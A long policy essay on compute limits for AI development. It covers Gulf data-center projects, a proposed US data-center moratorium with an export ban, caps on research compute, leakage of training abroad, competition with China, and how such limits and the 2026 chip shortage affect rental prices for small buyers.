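OpenAI and Oracle plan to run a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, on a campus that is eventually supposed to reach five gigawatts. The Emirati AI company G42 is building the cluster and Nvidia is supplying the chips, according to Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE*. The first 200 megawatts were due in the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). G42's data center subsidiary announced only in December that it had finished the two buildings. It is now starting to test the equipment before regular use, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The best-known American AI project overseas therefore had nothing in regular operation 19 months after its announcement, while Colossus 2 in Memphis was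 on course to reach a full gigawatt in 12 months.

In Saudi Arabia, the state-owned company Humain plans more than six gigawatts, the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) reports. Its latest deal with Nvidia covers 84 megawatts, 50 of them for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Martin (2026) reports in *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* that DataVolt, another Saudi company, is hurrying to finish a $1 billion data center that would sell computing power abroad. At the typical cost of a frontier site, $1 billion buys about 34 megawatts.

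These projects are small next to American construction. The Gulf's planned data centers are worth $153 billion, according to MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, so the planned Gulf data centers equal less than three months of that spending.

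### Why they went there

Stargate UAE's partners announced it in May 2025, more than a year before New York's pause, so American construction limits can't explain it. They said the project would run finished models for users and serve industries in the region, such as energy. It mostly responds to local demand and doesn't move frontier training out of the United States.

Electricity is probably a stronger draw for customers with no business in the region. Saudi Arabia can power AI data centers faster than the United States can, and at competitive cost, said Christian Bruch, the head of Siemens Energy, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia can power AI data centers at faster pace than US* (2026). Siemens Energy sells equipment for power plants and grids, so Bruch has an interest in seeing more of them built. But the United States does face delays. Imports met 71% of American demand for large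 power transformers in 2023, and the White House has since restricted foreign grid equipment, according to AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*.

AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, also thinks public opposition is leading American companies to explore offshoring. It cites a survey in which opposition to local data centers rose from 49% to 61% in four months. Rising opposition makes further limits more likely, but the survey doesn't show that any company has moved. Humain's American customer is unnamed, so nobody can check whether it lost a site at home or just wanted power sooner.

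The Gulf has also become riskier. The United Arab Emirates is revising its plans for the five-gigawatt campus after Iranian attacks, six people told Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Power is limited there too. At full size, the campus could use as much electricity as a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, 2026).

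The US government could make moving abroad even more expensive. On November 20, a day after the new chip rule took effect, President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers abroad, and said the administration would stop a planned one in Finland. Mollman (2026) reports in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* that Trump gave no details and had not yet discussed the idea with officials. The threat is too vague to count as a policy, but a high enough tax would keep machines in the United States even under a tight domestic limit.

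### Sites, companies and markets

If Congress limited compute and OpenAI responded by putting its next training cluster in Abu Dhabi, a limit on building sites wouldn't cover it. Lawfare notes that American regulators have no jurisdiction over data centers overseas and have fewer tools there.

A limit on companies would also cover their chips abroad. OpenAI would have to count its chips in Abu Dhabi along with those in Texas, and an auditor could demand the records for both. To escape the limit, OpenAI would have to relocate, be sold, or have an independent foreign company do the training. Each is much harder than leasing a building abroad. A developer that stopped being American would also lose the exemption in the November chip rule, which might make it harder to get chips.

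Neither kind of limit would apply to a Chinese or French developer. Congress could reach them with a market-access rule that barred anyone from selling a model in the United States unless its developer had followed the limit wherever it trained. The European Union's AI Act already works partly this way, because it covers companies that offer models in Europe regardless of where they are based. An American rule of this kind would affect only developers that want American customers, and it would be hard to apply to models whose weights anyone can download.

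A government could also set different rules for different kinds of work. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) argues that the policy question is which assets and workloads can go to which countries, and under what conditions. For example, Washington could let OpenAI serve Gulf customers from Abu Dhabi while requiring it to train its newest models in the United States.

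### What the AI Data Center Moratorium Act would stop

Sen. Bernie Sanders's moratorium bill would both limit data center sites and ban hardware exports. Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version with nine cosponsors in June 2026 (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Congress has passed neither bill.

Under the U.S. Senate version, a site counts as an AI data center if its owner uses it to develop or operate AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. A site also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either dense racks (20 kilowatts or more each) or liquid cooling. A 20-megawatt AI site would typically cost about $580 million, so this second test would exclude small operators, but the "at scale" test might still cover them.

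The bill would stop both construction and upgrading, including work already under way, so a developer would have to abandon half-built sites and might not be allowed to put newer chips in an old building. It could still use its existing machines for any purpose, so it could move chips from serving customers to training. The moratorium has no end date and would last until Congress passed laws on AI safety, on workers' share of the gains and on the effects of data centers, and expressly lifted it. A developer could expect to wait out New York's one-year pause but not this moratorium, so even a foreign site that took three years to build could be worth starting.

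Section 4 of the bill is meant to close that route. It would require the Commerce Department to ban exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and storage for AI use to any country without comparable laws. It doesn't provide for licenses or exempt American-owned companies. These laws include government approval of AI products before release and union jobs at data centers. Hardly any country has both, so the ban would at first cover most of the world, including close allies.

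The United States doesn't have those laws either. If Canada passed them before Congress did, American developers could send chips to Canada but still couldn't install them in Texas. Training would then move abroad, but to a country with rules as strict as the ones Sanders wants, so the critics would be wrong that work would move to places with weaker rules.

### What could still move

American developers could probably still rent chips that are already abroad. Section 4 restricts shipments and transfers of hardware, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has long held that renting out computing power isn't an export. By Epoch AI's estimate, about 18% of the world's AI compute is outside both the United States and China, equal to a quarter of the American stock. Developers would have to outbid the current tenants, which would move some training abroad without adding compute there. The rented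 clusters would also age, since their owners couldn't buy American replacements.

New capacity could use chips that aren't American designs, but there are few of them, and using certain Huawei chips could break American law. The supply could grow over several years, because Taiwanese factories that lost Nvidia's orders could make chips for designers outside the United States. Washington would then have to extend its rules on foreign products made with American technology to cover those chips.

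Section 4 would cut off foreign rivals' supply of new American hardware, but they could keep training on the chips they already have, because the bill doesn't limit how those chips are used.

A rough calculation shows how much the moratorium's effect on the world total depends on section 4. Without section 4, if the moratorium canceled 10 gigawatts in the United States and leakage were 70%, as in the Danish carbon tax study, 7 gigawatts would be built abroad and the world total would fall by 3. With section 4 in force and leakage of, say, 5%, half a gigawatt would be built abroad and the world total would fall by 9.5.

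The 5% is a guess, and smuggling could push it up. Smugglers already supply China. A nearly worldwide ban would give them many more customers, and customs officers in allied countries would have little reason to help enforce it.

### Capping research instead of buildings

Another approach limits what developers do in data centers, rather than the data centers themselves. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), by Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposes a cap on the share of its compute that an AI company uses for capabilities research. Capabilities research includes training stronger models, running experiments to improve algorithms and data, and running AI systems that help with either.

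Each company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and publish the totals for an outside auditor to check. In the proposal's example, a company cuts the share of its compute used for capabilities from 66% to 20%, raises the share used to serve customers from 19% to 51%, and increases the share used for safety. The proposal estimates that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors, by about a year.

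Moving machines abroad wouldn't help a company get around this cap, because the auditor would count all its compute, wherever it was located. If a company had a million H100-equivalents and used 66% of them for capabilities research, a 15% cap would cut its research compute from 660,000 to 150,000. To get back to 660,000, it would need 4.4 million in total. The cap therefore gives the company a reason to build more data centers, and the easiest place to build them may well be at home. The company would also keep its chips and could earn money from those it took off research, although a sudden increase in capacity for customers would affect the price of compute.

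A company would have more to gain from leaving the United States under an absolute cap on research compute than under a percentage cap. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a hard limit on a company's total research compute, with a rising tax below it and a separate limit on single training runs. A company at the hard limit couldn't do more research by expanding, however many customers it served. As under a percentage cap, though, it would have to move the company and not just the machines to escape the limit.

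The easier way around a limit is to have someone else do the research. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that the basic way to cheat on nearly any such limit is to do the forbidden work on unmonitored compute. In the version on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen list outside compute among the loopholes that worry them most, and want companies to state explicitly that they aren't using it. A foreign partner could run the experiments and send back the results or the finished weights over a network.

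A research cap doesn't remove any compute, so the leakage rate has to be redefined as the research that moves outside the cap divided by the research the cap stops. The company in the example gives up 510,000 H100-equivalents of research. If a foreign partner did 51,000 H100-equivalents of research on its behalf, leakage would be 10%. Dean and Larsen think thorough auditing could hold errors in a company's accounts to about 6%, but an auditor can only check records that exist, and an overseas partner may not keep any.

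California may try a cap first. On December 8, 2026, Sen. Josh Becker introduced SB 27, a state bill that would cap the share of compute used for research from April 2027. It would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in a year and have trained a model with over 10²⁵ operations. Legislators haven't yet chosen the percentage. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) supports the bill but points out that companies might hand research to startups that it doesn't cover, or do it with models below the threshold. Independent checks of the compute figures would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Until then, the state would have to trust what developers reported about their machines in other countries. California also can't restrict chip exports to back up a cap, as Congress could.

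A related proposal would make developers wait before using a new model in their own research. Like a research cap, the waiting period would apply wherever the machines were. In the forum post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as about equal to waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two.

### Would foreign rivals gain anyway?

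Even if every American company and chip stayed in the United States, the most advanced training could still end up abroad. Chinese developers would continue at their usual speed while American developers slowed down, and eventually the leading model would be Chinese. Rules about American sites or companies cannot prevent this.

AI executives have worried for years that limits in the United States would push developers abroad, and the moratorium bill's findings unintentionally reflect this. They cite Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei as open to slowing down, but both made that conditional on other countries slowing down too. The bill doesn't make the moratorium's start depend on that condition.

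Supporters of a unilateral American slowdown reply that Chinese developers depend on American progress through distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), reuse of American algorithms, and theft of model weights. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, put the American lead at about four to eight months but estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. They therefore expect Chinese progress to slow to between a third and two-thirds of its present speed without new American work to copy.

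That is a forecast by people who favor slowing down, and nobody has measured the effect. It has some indirect support. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, yet the American lead is only months long. Copying would explain how Chinese developers keep up with so little compute. Anthropic also blames distillation, along with gaps in the chip controls, though it has an obvious interest in stopping rivals from copying its models. But efficient research in China would explain the short lead too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in 13 months, but that figure doesn't show how much of the change came from copying and how much from original work.

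Copying also helps a follower only until it catches up. If American developers stopped improving their models, Chinese developers could close the gap fairly cheaply by copying the existing ones, but would then have to make their own discoveries. So the reply gives more reason to think China wouldn't get far ahead than to think it wouldn't catch up. A research cap could even make distillation easier, because companies would have more compute for serving customers, some of whom may be rivals collecting outputs.

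The United States has more room to slow down than its lead in months suggests, because its developers have more compute. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. The table combines Parrack's ratios with Larsen and Dean's example, on the assumption that developers in both countries would spend 66% of their compute on capabilities without a cap.

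| Cap on American capabilities research | Research compute, American lab ÷ Chinese lab | Research compute, United States ÷ China |
|---|---|---|
| None (66%) | 3.5 | 9.0 |
| 30% | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| 20% | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 15% | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 0.3 | 0.7 |

At a cap of about 19%, a leading American lab would have the same research compute as its Chinese rival. At 15%, it would have somewhat less than its rival, although the United States as a whole would still have twice as much as China. The national figure matters less if American labs compete while China pools its resources, an objection that Parrack also considers. At 5%, the share that the August proposal by Lifland and colleagues would leave, the Chinese lab and China as a whole would both have more than their American counterparts.

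A lab with slightly less research compute than its rival would lose an existing lead only gradually. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to a square-root relationship. By that rule, a lab with 80% of its rival's compute does research at about 89% of its rival's speed. If it started six months ahead, it would lose a little over a month of its lead each year. Copying would make the lead shrink faster. So would a failure of export controls, because every ratio in the table depends on China staying short of chips.

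Security could matter more than any of these ratios. If Chinese spies can steal a new model's weights soon after training, racing ahead gains the United States very little. Parrack and Lifland's group both argue that a slower pace would give American labs time to protect their models better. That is plausible only if the labs use the time to improve security, which a limit on compute wouldn't require them to do.

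The objection about rivals is stronger against a construction moratorium than against a research cap. A moratorium would freeze the American stock of chips, the country's main advantage, while a research cap would let it keep growing. If China's compute doubled every year while America's stood still, a nine-to-one lead would disappear in a little over three years. Section 4 would slow the growth of China's compute, but Huawei would keep producing chips.

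A research cap is also quicker to undo than a construction moratorium. Lifland and colleagues expect that the United States would speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. A company could switch its chips back to training within days or weeks of a cap being lifted, but after a two-year construction moratorium it would first have to build the data centers.

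## How do different compute limits change the price of compute?

When a limit removes compute that people still want, the price rises until buyers cut back or other suppliers make up the shortfall. Elasticities measure how strongly buyers and suppliers respond to price. When the price rises by 1%, the elasticity of demand is the percentage by which buyers reduce their use, and the elasticity of supply is the percentage by which suppliers increase what they offer. If the demand elasticity is 0.5, for example, a 10% price increase makes buyers use 5% less.

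Suppose a limit removes r percent of supply and the price then rises by p percent. Buyers use less (demand elasticity × p) and the remaining suppliers offer more (supply elasticity × p). The market balances when the two together make up for what the limit removed, so

p ≈ r ÷ (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

Suppose a limit removes 10% of the supply of compute, and demand has an elasticity of 0.5. If no other supplier can respond, the price rises by about 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20%. If the remaining supply also has an elasticity of 0.5, the price rises by about 10 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5) = 10%. This approximation works best for small changes. An exact calculation with constant elasticities gives 23% and 11%.

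The 10% is a share of the capacity companies would have had without the limit, not of last year's total. If capacity would have grown from 100 units to 150 and a limit blocks 15 of them, supply is 10% lower than it would have been but still 35% higher than the year before. Rents could still fall that year, but by less than they would have without the limit.

### How elastic are demand and supply?

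The elasticities of 0.5 are only illustrative, and there appear to be no published estimates for AI compute. The closest figures are for finished AI models. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that paid use, measured in tokens, grew 79% in a month while the average price fell 39%. If the lower price had caused all of that growth, the demand elasticity would be about 1.2, calculated from logarithms because the changes are so large. A 10% cut in supply would then raise the price by about 8% if no other supplier responded, compared with 20% at an elasticity of 0.5.

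But 1.2 is probably too high. Demand was already growing, since spending had risen 40% the month before. The average price also falls when users switch to cheaper models. And these are prices for tokens, which better software can lower even while chip rents rise, as they did that month.

New chip factories and large sites take more than a year to build, so the 20% case is a better guide to the first year of a limit, and the 10% case is a better guide to later years.

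### Why relocation and price rises pull against each other

The formula puts numbers on the tension between the two halves of the critics' argument. If all the replacement supply is abroad and Americans can rent it over a network, the price rise depends directly on the leakage rate:

p ≈ r × (1 − leakage rate) ÷ demand elasticity

With 10% of supply removed and a demand elasticity of 0.5, the results are:

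| Leakage rate | Capacity added abroad, as a share of original supply | Price rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 30% | 3% | 14% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 70% | 7% | 6% |
| 100% | 10% | 0% |

The more of the blocked capacity that gets built abroad, the less prices rise at home. Critics who predict both higher prices and training moving abroad can partly reconcile the two by placing them at different times. Rental prices might jump in the first year, when almost no replacement capacity is ready, and training might move later as foreign sites open. That forecast is coherent, but it implies that the price rise is largely temporary.

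In a worldwide rental market, a limit in one country also raises prices in others. The United States has about 72% of the world's AI compute, so a 10% cut there removes about 7% of the world total. If the elasticity of demand is 0.5 and other suppliers don't change their output, rents would rise about 14% worldwide.

### Which way does each limit push prices?

A construction limit raises the price of renting compute at home because nobody can use a chip without a building and power. It could also make chips cheaper to buy. If American companies had nowhere to install new chips, Nvidia would have to find buyers elsewhere or cut its prices, while the owners of working data centers could charge more.

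An export control lowers domestic rents for compute if American data centers have room for the chips that stay. Otherwise, the extra chips sit in storage and rents don't change. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) quotes Amazon and Microsoft executives who said in October 2025 that they were limited more by power or space than by chips. Amazon's chief executive, Andrew Jassy, thought chips might eventually become the bottleneck. According to Epoch AI, demand for chips exceeded supply by November 2026, so keeping chips at home would probably lower rents more now than in 2025.

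Unlike a ban on shipping chips, a limit on remote access can free up clusters that already have a building and power. If a Chinese tenant has to give up a cluster in Malaysia, an American company can rent it. That could lower the rental price of compute for Americans even when every site in the United States is full.

A use cap on frontier developers, such as a research cap, may also free capacity for others if the developers rent out the chips they take off research. Some companies already rent out spare capacity, including AI startups that took on too many servers, according to brokers cited in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*. If the developers instead used the freed chips to serve their own customers, AI services would get cheaper before chip rentals did.

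An export ban by itself tends to lower the price of renting compute in America. Combined with a construction moratorium, as in Sen. Sanders's bill, it would raise that price, because it would stop anyone from building the foreign capacity that Americans could otherwise rent. With the leakage rates assumed earlier for the bill, 70% without the export ban and 5% with it, a 10% cut in supply would raise rents by 6% without the ban and 19% with it. The ban would also make the moratorium better at slowing AI.

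### What happened to rental prices in 2026

Rental prices rose sharply during the year. In April, the research firm SemiAnalysis launched an index of one-year H100 rentals, and its *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that prices were up 40%. This was unusual for a chip released in 2022, because chips normally get cheaper as better ones arrive.

Ornn, another index publisher, put the B200's rental price at $6.11 an hour on May 30. The price then fell, and in June traders on the prediction market Kalshi doubted that it would pass that level again, according to TechNews' *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026). By September 7 it was $6.75. 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that Ornn's price for the H100 had meanwhile risen 22% in a month, from $2.69 to $3.28. The H200 was at $4.56.

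A third publisher, Silicon Data, compared different lengths of contract. Its figures, in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, show how much B200 prices rose between May and November:

| Type of B200 rental | Price rise, May to November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Spot | 28% |
| 12-month contract | 22% |
| 24-month contract | 14% |

Figures from different publishers can't be joined into one series because they measure different things. In mid-October, an index of actual transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). This 29% gap is larger than the price rise in either of the worked cases. According to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, SemiAnalysis combines prices from large clouds, smaller clouds and marketplaces with surveys of contract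 prices. Ornn's H100 price ranged from the mid-$2 range to above $3 within 30 days. The effect of a modest limit would be hard to distinguish from noise in these data.

### Demand, memory, power or regulation?

Demand is the best-supported explanation for the rise. SemiAnalysis attributes it to a surge in the use of Anthropic's models, growing use of open models, and new funding for AI startups. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $9 billion to over $25 billion in about a quarter. By September, companies that couldn't get enough of Nvidia's newest chips were renting H100s instead. Open models add to the demand for older chips, according to Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*. It finds that the cheapest suitable open model completes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs.

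Memory chips also became more expensive, which raises the cost of a new server but not the cost of running an H100 installed in 2023. Memory prices can therefore have raised H100 rents only indirectly, by making new servers a less attractive alternative. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise in memory prices to the same surge in AI demand.

Power shortages limit the supply of compute much as construction limits do, and the two can overlap. A permit pause removes no compute if the grid couldn't have supplied the site anyway. This makes it hard to tell how much each one reduces supply, and nobody seems to have published a breakdown.

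Construction limits probably did not cause the 2026 price increase, because they came too late. SemiAnalysis reported the 40% rise three months before New York's pause and four months before Texas's. Local opposition had blocked or delayed projects earlier, but large sites take so long to build that few of the projects stopped in 2025 or 2026 would have been open by November.

Limits could still have raised prices through expectations. If cloud companies expected a shortage in 2028, they might demand higher prices for long contracts today. In that case, prices for long contracts should have risen at least as much as spot prices, but they rose only half as much. This suggests that buyers and sellers saw the shortage mainly as a current problem, though the evidence is weak because spot prices usually swing more and a B200 will be an old chip in two years.

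### Did the November chip rule lower prices?

The chip rule that took effect on November 19 was an early test of whether an export limit can make compute cheaper outside the restricted market. Within a week, rents for the B300, a newer Blackwell chip than the B200, were falling, and Asian data centers were looking for American customers. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) quotes the head of the firm Liquid Compute, who said the data centers were "trying to broker it into the US". *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that owners also put thousands of B300s up for sale, and that the company GPU Mart attributed the surge to the rule.

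In the week to November 28, the implied rental price of a B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85 an hour, while the price of a B200 rose 4.7% to $9.52 and H100 and H200 prices also rose, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). If the rule had already made compute cheaper in general, the other chips' prices should have fallen too.

Weaker demand may also explain the fall in prices. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply" in recent weeks, some of which may have come from startups that had rented more than they needed. However, the timing and the Asian sellers point to the rule. One week of prices is too little data to separate the two explanations.

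Earlier figures give a rough upper limit for the rule's effect. China has about 10% of the world's AI compute within its borders. If Chinese companies rent 23% to 37% of their total compute abroad, as the Institute for Progress and ChinaTalk estimate, those rentals are 3% to 6% of the world total. If every Chinese tenant left and others rented that compute instead, rents for everyone else would fall by about 6% to 12% at a demand elasticity of 0.5. The actual fall should be smaller, since some leases don't need a license and BIS may approve others.

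Chinese buyers, by contrast, faced rising prices. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the black-market price of a B300 rack had climbed to $2.8 million by early November. This was before the rule, but Nvidia was already pressing its partners to reserve 51% of their capacity for non-Chinese customers.

### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act was an attempt to use export policy to help American buyers directly. Under the Senate version, a chipmaker seeking a license to sell advanced AI chips to China or about two dozen other countries of concern would first have to offer them publicly to American buyers. The chipmaker would also have to certify that it had no backlog of American orders and didn't expect the sale to cause one in the next 12 months.

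Supporters of the GAIN AI Act said American companies shouldn't have to wait behind Chinese technology giants for chips. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips were booked about 12 months ahead in late 2024, according to Cointelegraph. American Action Forum's *The GAIN AI Act in Context* lists small businesses and universities among the bill's intended beneficiaries.

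Nvidia replied that it never deprives American customers to serve other countries. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI* agrees that the bill addresses a problem that doesn't exist, citing White House official Michael Kratsios's statement in July 2025 that there were "more than enough chips" for the next couple of years. The shortage of new chips in 2026 contradicts that forecast. The article also argues, without relying on the forecast, that the licensing paperwork could delay deliveries to Americans as well as foreigners, and that the bill would restrict older chips that pose no security threat.

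Brookings objects that the bill would push down the prices American chipmakers could charge, at home as well as abroad. A foreign buyer who knows that an American can take over the deal at the last minute has less reason to negotiate seriously, and public notices would show rivals the chipmaker's pending sales. Lower prices would hurt Nvidia, but American buyers would pay less, which is close to what the bill's supporters wanted.

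Small buyers might not see that benefit. American Action Forum argues that startups and universities mostly can't afford to buy advanced chips, so they rent from large cloud companies. If so, a right to buy chips first would mainly help the cloud companies, and smaller users would gain only if those companies lowered their rental prices. But the article separates scarcity from affordability too sharply, because scarcity is one reason the chips cost so much.

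The number of chips that could be redirected to American buyers has also shrunk. In 2024 China provided 13% of Nvidia's revenue and the United States 47%, so redirecting China's share could have meaningfully increased American supply. By late 2026, restrictions by Washington and Beijing had left few legal exports to China to redirect.

The Trump administration opposed the bill. Its AI adviser David Sacks urged Republican senators to drop it in September 2025, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The Senate still included it in the annual defense bill, which passed 77–20 that October, as Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reports. The House version had no such provision. By early December the measure had lost momentum, according to two sources cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for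 AI chips not expected to make it* (2025), and MeriTalk confirms that negotiators left it out of the final agreement. The defense bill became law on December 18, 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025).

American buyers therefore have no legal priority for chips. The amendment's sponsor, Sen. Jim Banks, has since promoted a different bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would write into law President Trump's restrictions on exporting the most advanced chips to foreign adversaries. The Senate's next defense bill includes the act, according to *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

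### Would the Diffusion Rule have raised prices?

Critics of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the US government dropped before it took effect, predicted that it would make chips more expensive. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) argued that "artificially induced supply scarcity will drive up prices" for advanced chips. In that account, the roughly 150 middle-tier countries would lose, as would companies without special authorization to ship chips there. Authorized companies, mostly big American cloud providers, would gain by selling scarce capacity at high prices.

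The prediction is plausible for those countries, where the rule would have capped supply while demand kept growing. But it doesn't show that prices would have risen in the United States. Chips that couldn't go to India or Brazil would have been available to American and allied buyers, and according to the same article, the rule would have lowered world demand for American chips. Lower foreign demand would tend to reduce prices for everyone who could still buy freely.

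Over many years, export limits could raise prices even at home if chipmakers earned less abroad and so designed and ordered fewer chips. That risk is small while Nvidia can sell nearly everything it makes, but it would grow if the overhang of late 2026 became a lasting surplus.

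## Do academics, nonprofits and small businesses pay first?

Small buyers who rent AI chips on demand, without a contract, must spend more or use less as soon as prices rise. Nebius, a cloud company specializing in AI, raised its on-demand hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% on October 1, 2026, as Ewan Scott (2026) reports in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*.

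A long contract protects against this, but small buyers often can't sign one. CoreWeave, one of the biggest AI cloud companies, raised prices by more than 20% in late 2025 and now makes smaller customers commit for three years instead of one, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. A university lab can't easily promise money from a grant it hasn't won. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the National Science Foundation made about 20% fewer new grants in fiscal year 2025 and that the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%.

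Roman Chernin, a co-founder of Nebius, told a panel held by The Information that startups had signed three- and four-year deals in an earlier shortage "not knowing if they would even still exist" when the deals ended.

### What a price increase does to a $100,000 budget

EconoTimes reported an H100 transaction price of $2.74 an hour for mid-October 2026. At that price, a lab with $100,000 can buy about 36,500 chip-hours. If the price rises by 20%, to $3.29, the same money buys about 30,400, or 17% fewer, and the lab would need another $20,000 to make up the difference.

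The table applies other price increases to the same budget. A 10% cut in supply would raise prices by roughly 6% if 70% of the lost capacity reappeared abroad and the demand elasticity were 0.5. The last column shows how many days the lab could run four chips nonstop.

| Price increase | Price per hour | Chip-hours | Days with four chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.74 | 36,500 | 380 |
| 6% | $2.90 | 34,400 | 359 |
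| 20% | $3.29 | 30,400 | 317 |
| 32% | $3.62 | 27,600 | 288 |

If the price of compute rises 20%, a lab with a fixed budget has to cut its use by about 17%. At a demand elasticity of 0.5, buyers as a whole cut theirs by only about 9%. The lab bears a disproportionate share of the total reduction because it can't raise its spending as other buyers can.

Small buyers may also pay more to begin with. At the median advertised rate of $3.53, $100,000 buys 28,300 chip-hours. The lab loses more compute by paying the advertised rate instead of the transaction price than it would from a 20% price increase.

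### Who lost access in the 2026 shortage

The 2026 shortage came mostly from demand, but it still gives some idea of how suppliers treat small customers when compute is scarce. In April, The Information reported that Microsoft and other cloud companies were diverting chips to their own teams and bigger customers, while AI startups competed for the rest at higher prices. Microsoft and Nvidia didn't immediately respond to questions about the report, according to MT Newswires' *Market Chatter* (2026).

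Krea, a startup that makes image-generation models, had rented several hundred Blackwell chips for six months at $2.80 an hour each, when cloud companies were competing for its business. When it wanted more, some sales representatives couldn't be reached at first, then later quoted much higher prices and asked for a three-year commitment. Krea ended up paying 32% more, according to Digital Today, which retells The Information's reporting. At the new rate of about $3.70 an hour, 300 chips running all year would cost $2.4 million more than before.

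Many of the two- and three-year contracts that had protected startups were expiring, which let cloud companies raise the price or give the capacity to another customer. A reserved contract may therefore only delay a price increase. Companies whose contracts expire during a shortage can be affected almost as early as those that rent on demand.

These startups had money from well-known venture capital firms, including Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz. If they struggled, companies with less money probably did worse. But there seems to be no similar reporting on universities or nonprofits, so the claim that suppliers dropped them first in 2026 has little direct support.

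Large organizations ran short of compute too. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads a research group at Nvidia, told Fortune (2026) that Nvidia's teams wanted more chips than they could get. OpenAI announced it would close its video app Sora, partly to free compute for coding and business products. Unlike Krea, which had to accept a supplier's terms, OpenAI could choose what to give up.

By December, the smallest buyers may have been better off than medium-sized ones. Elon Musk said rents were rising sharply for large clusters with fast connections and falling for smaller systems that don't need them, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026). Musk didn't give measured prices, and his company SpaceXAI rents out a large cluster. But it makes sense that a lab needing one eight-chip server would have an easier time than a startup needing a thousand connected chips.

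### What academic researchers use

Most academic AI projects use very few chips. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 229 first authors, most of them at universities, about 312 papers. Projects usually used between one and eight chips, most often Nvidia's A100, a generation older than the H100. Accepted papers used a median of four chips, and the median project lasted 123 days. Running four chips nonstop for that long takes about 11,800 chip-hours, so the $100,000 budget would cover three such projects before a 20% price increase and about two and a half after.

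The survey probably understates how much compute researchers want. Hao and colleagues recruited people who had finished a paper, which leaves out anyone who gave up for lack of chips. Among authors whose answers they could compare with the published paper, 46% had used more chips than the paper reported, often for experiments that the paper left out.

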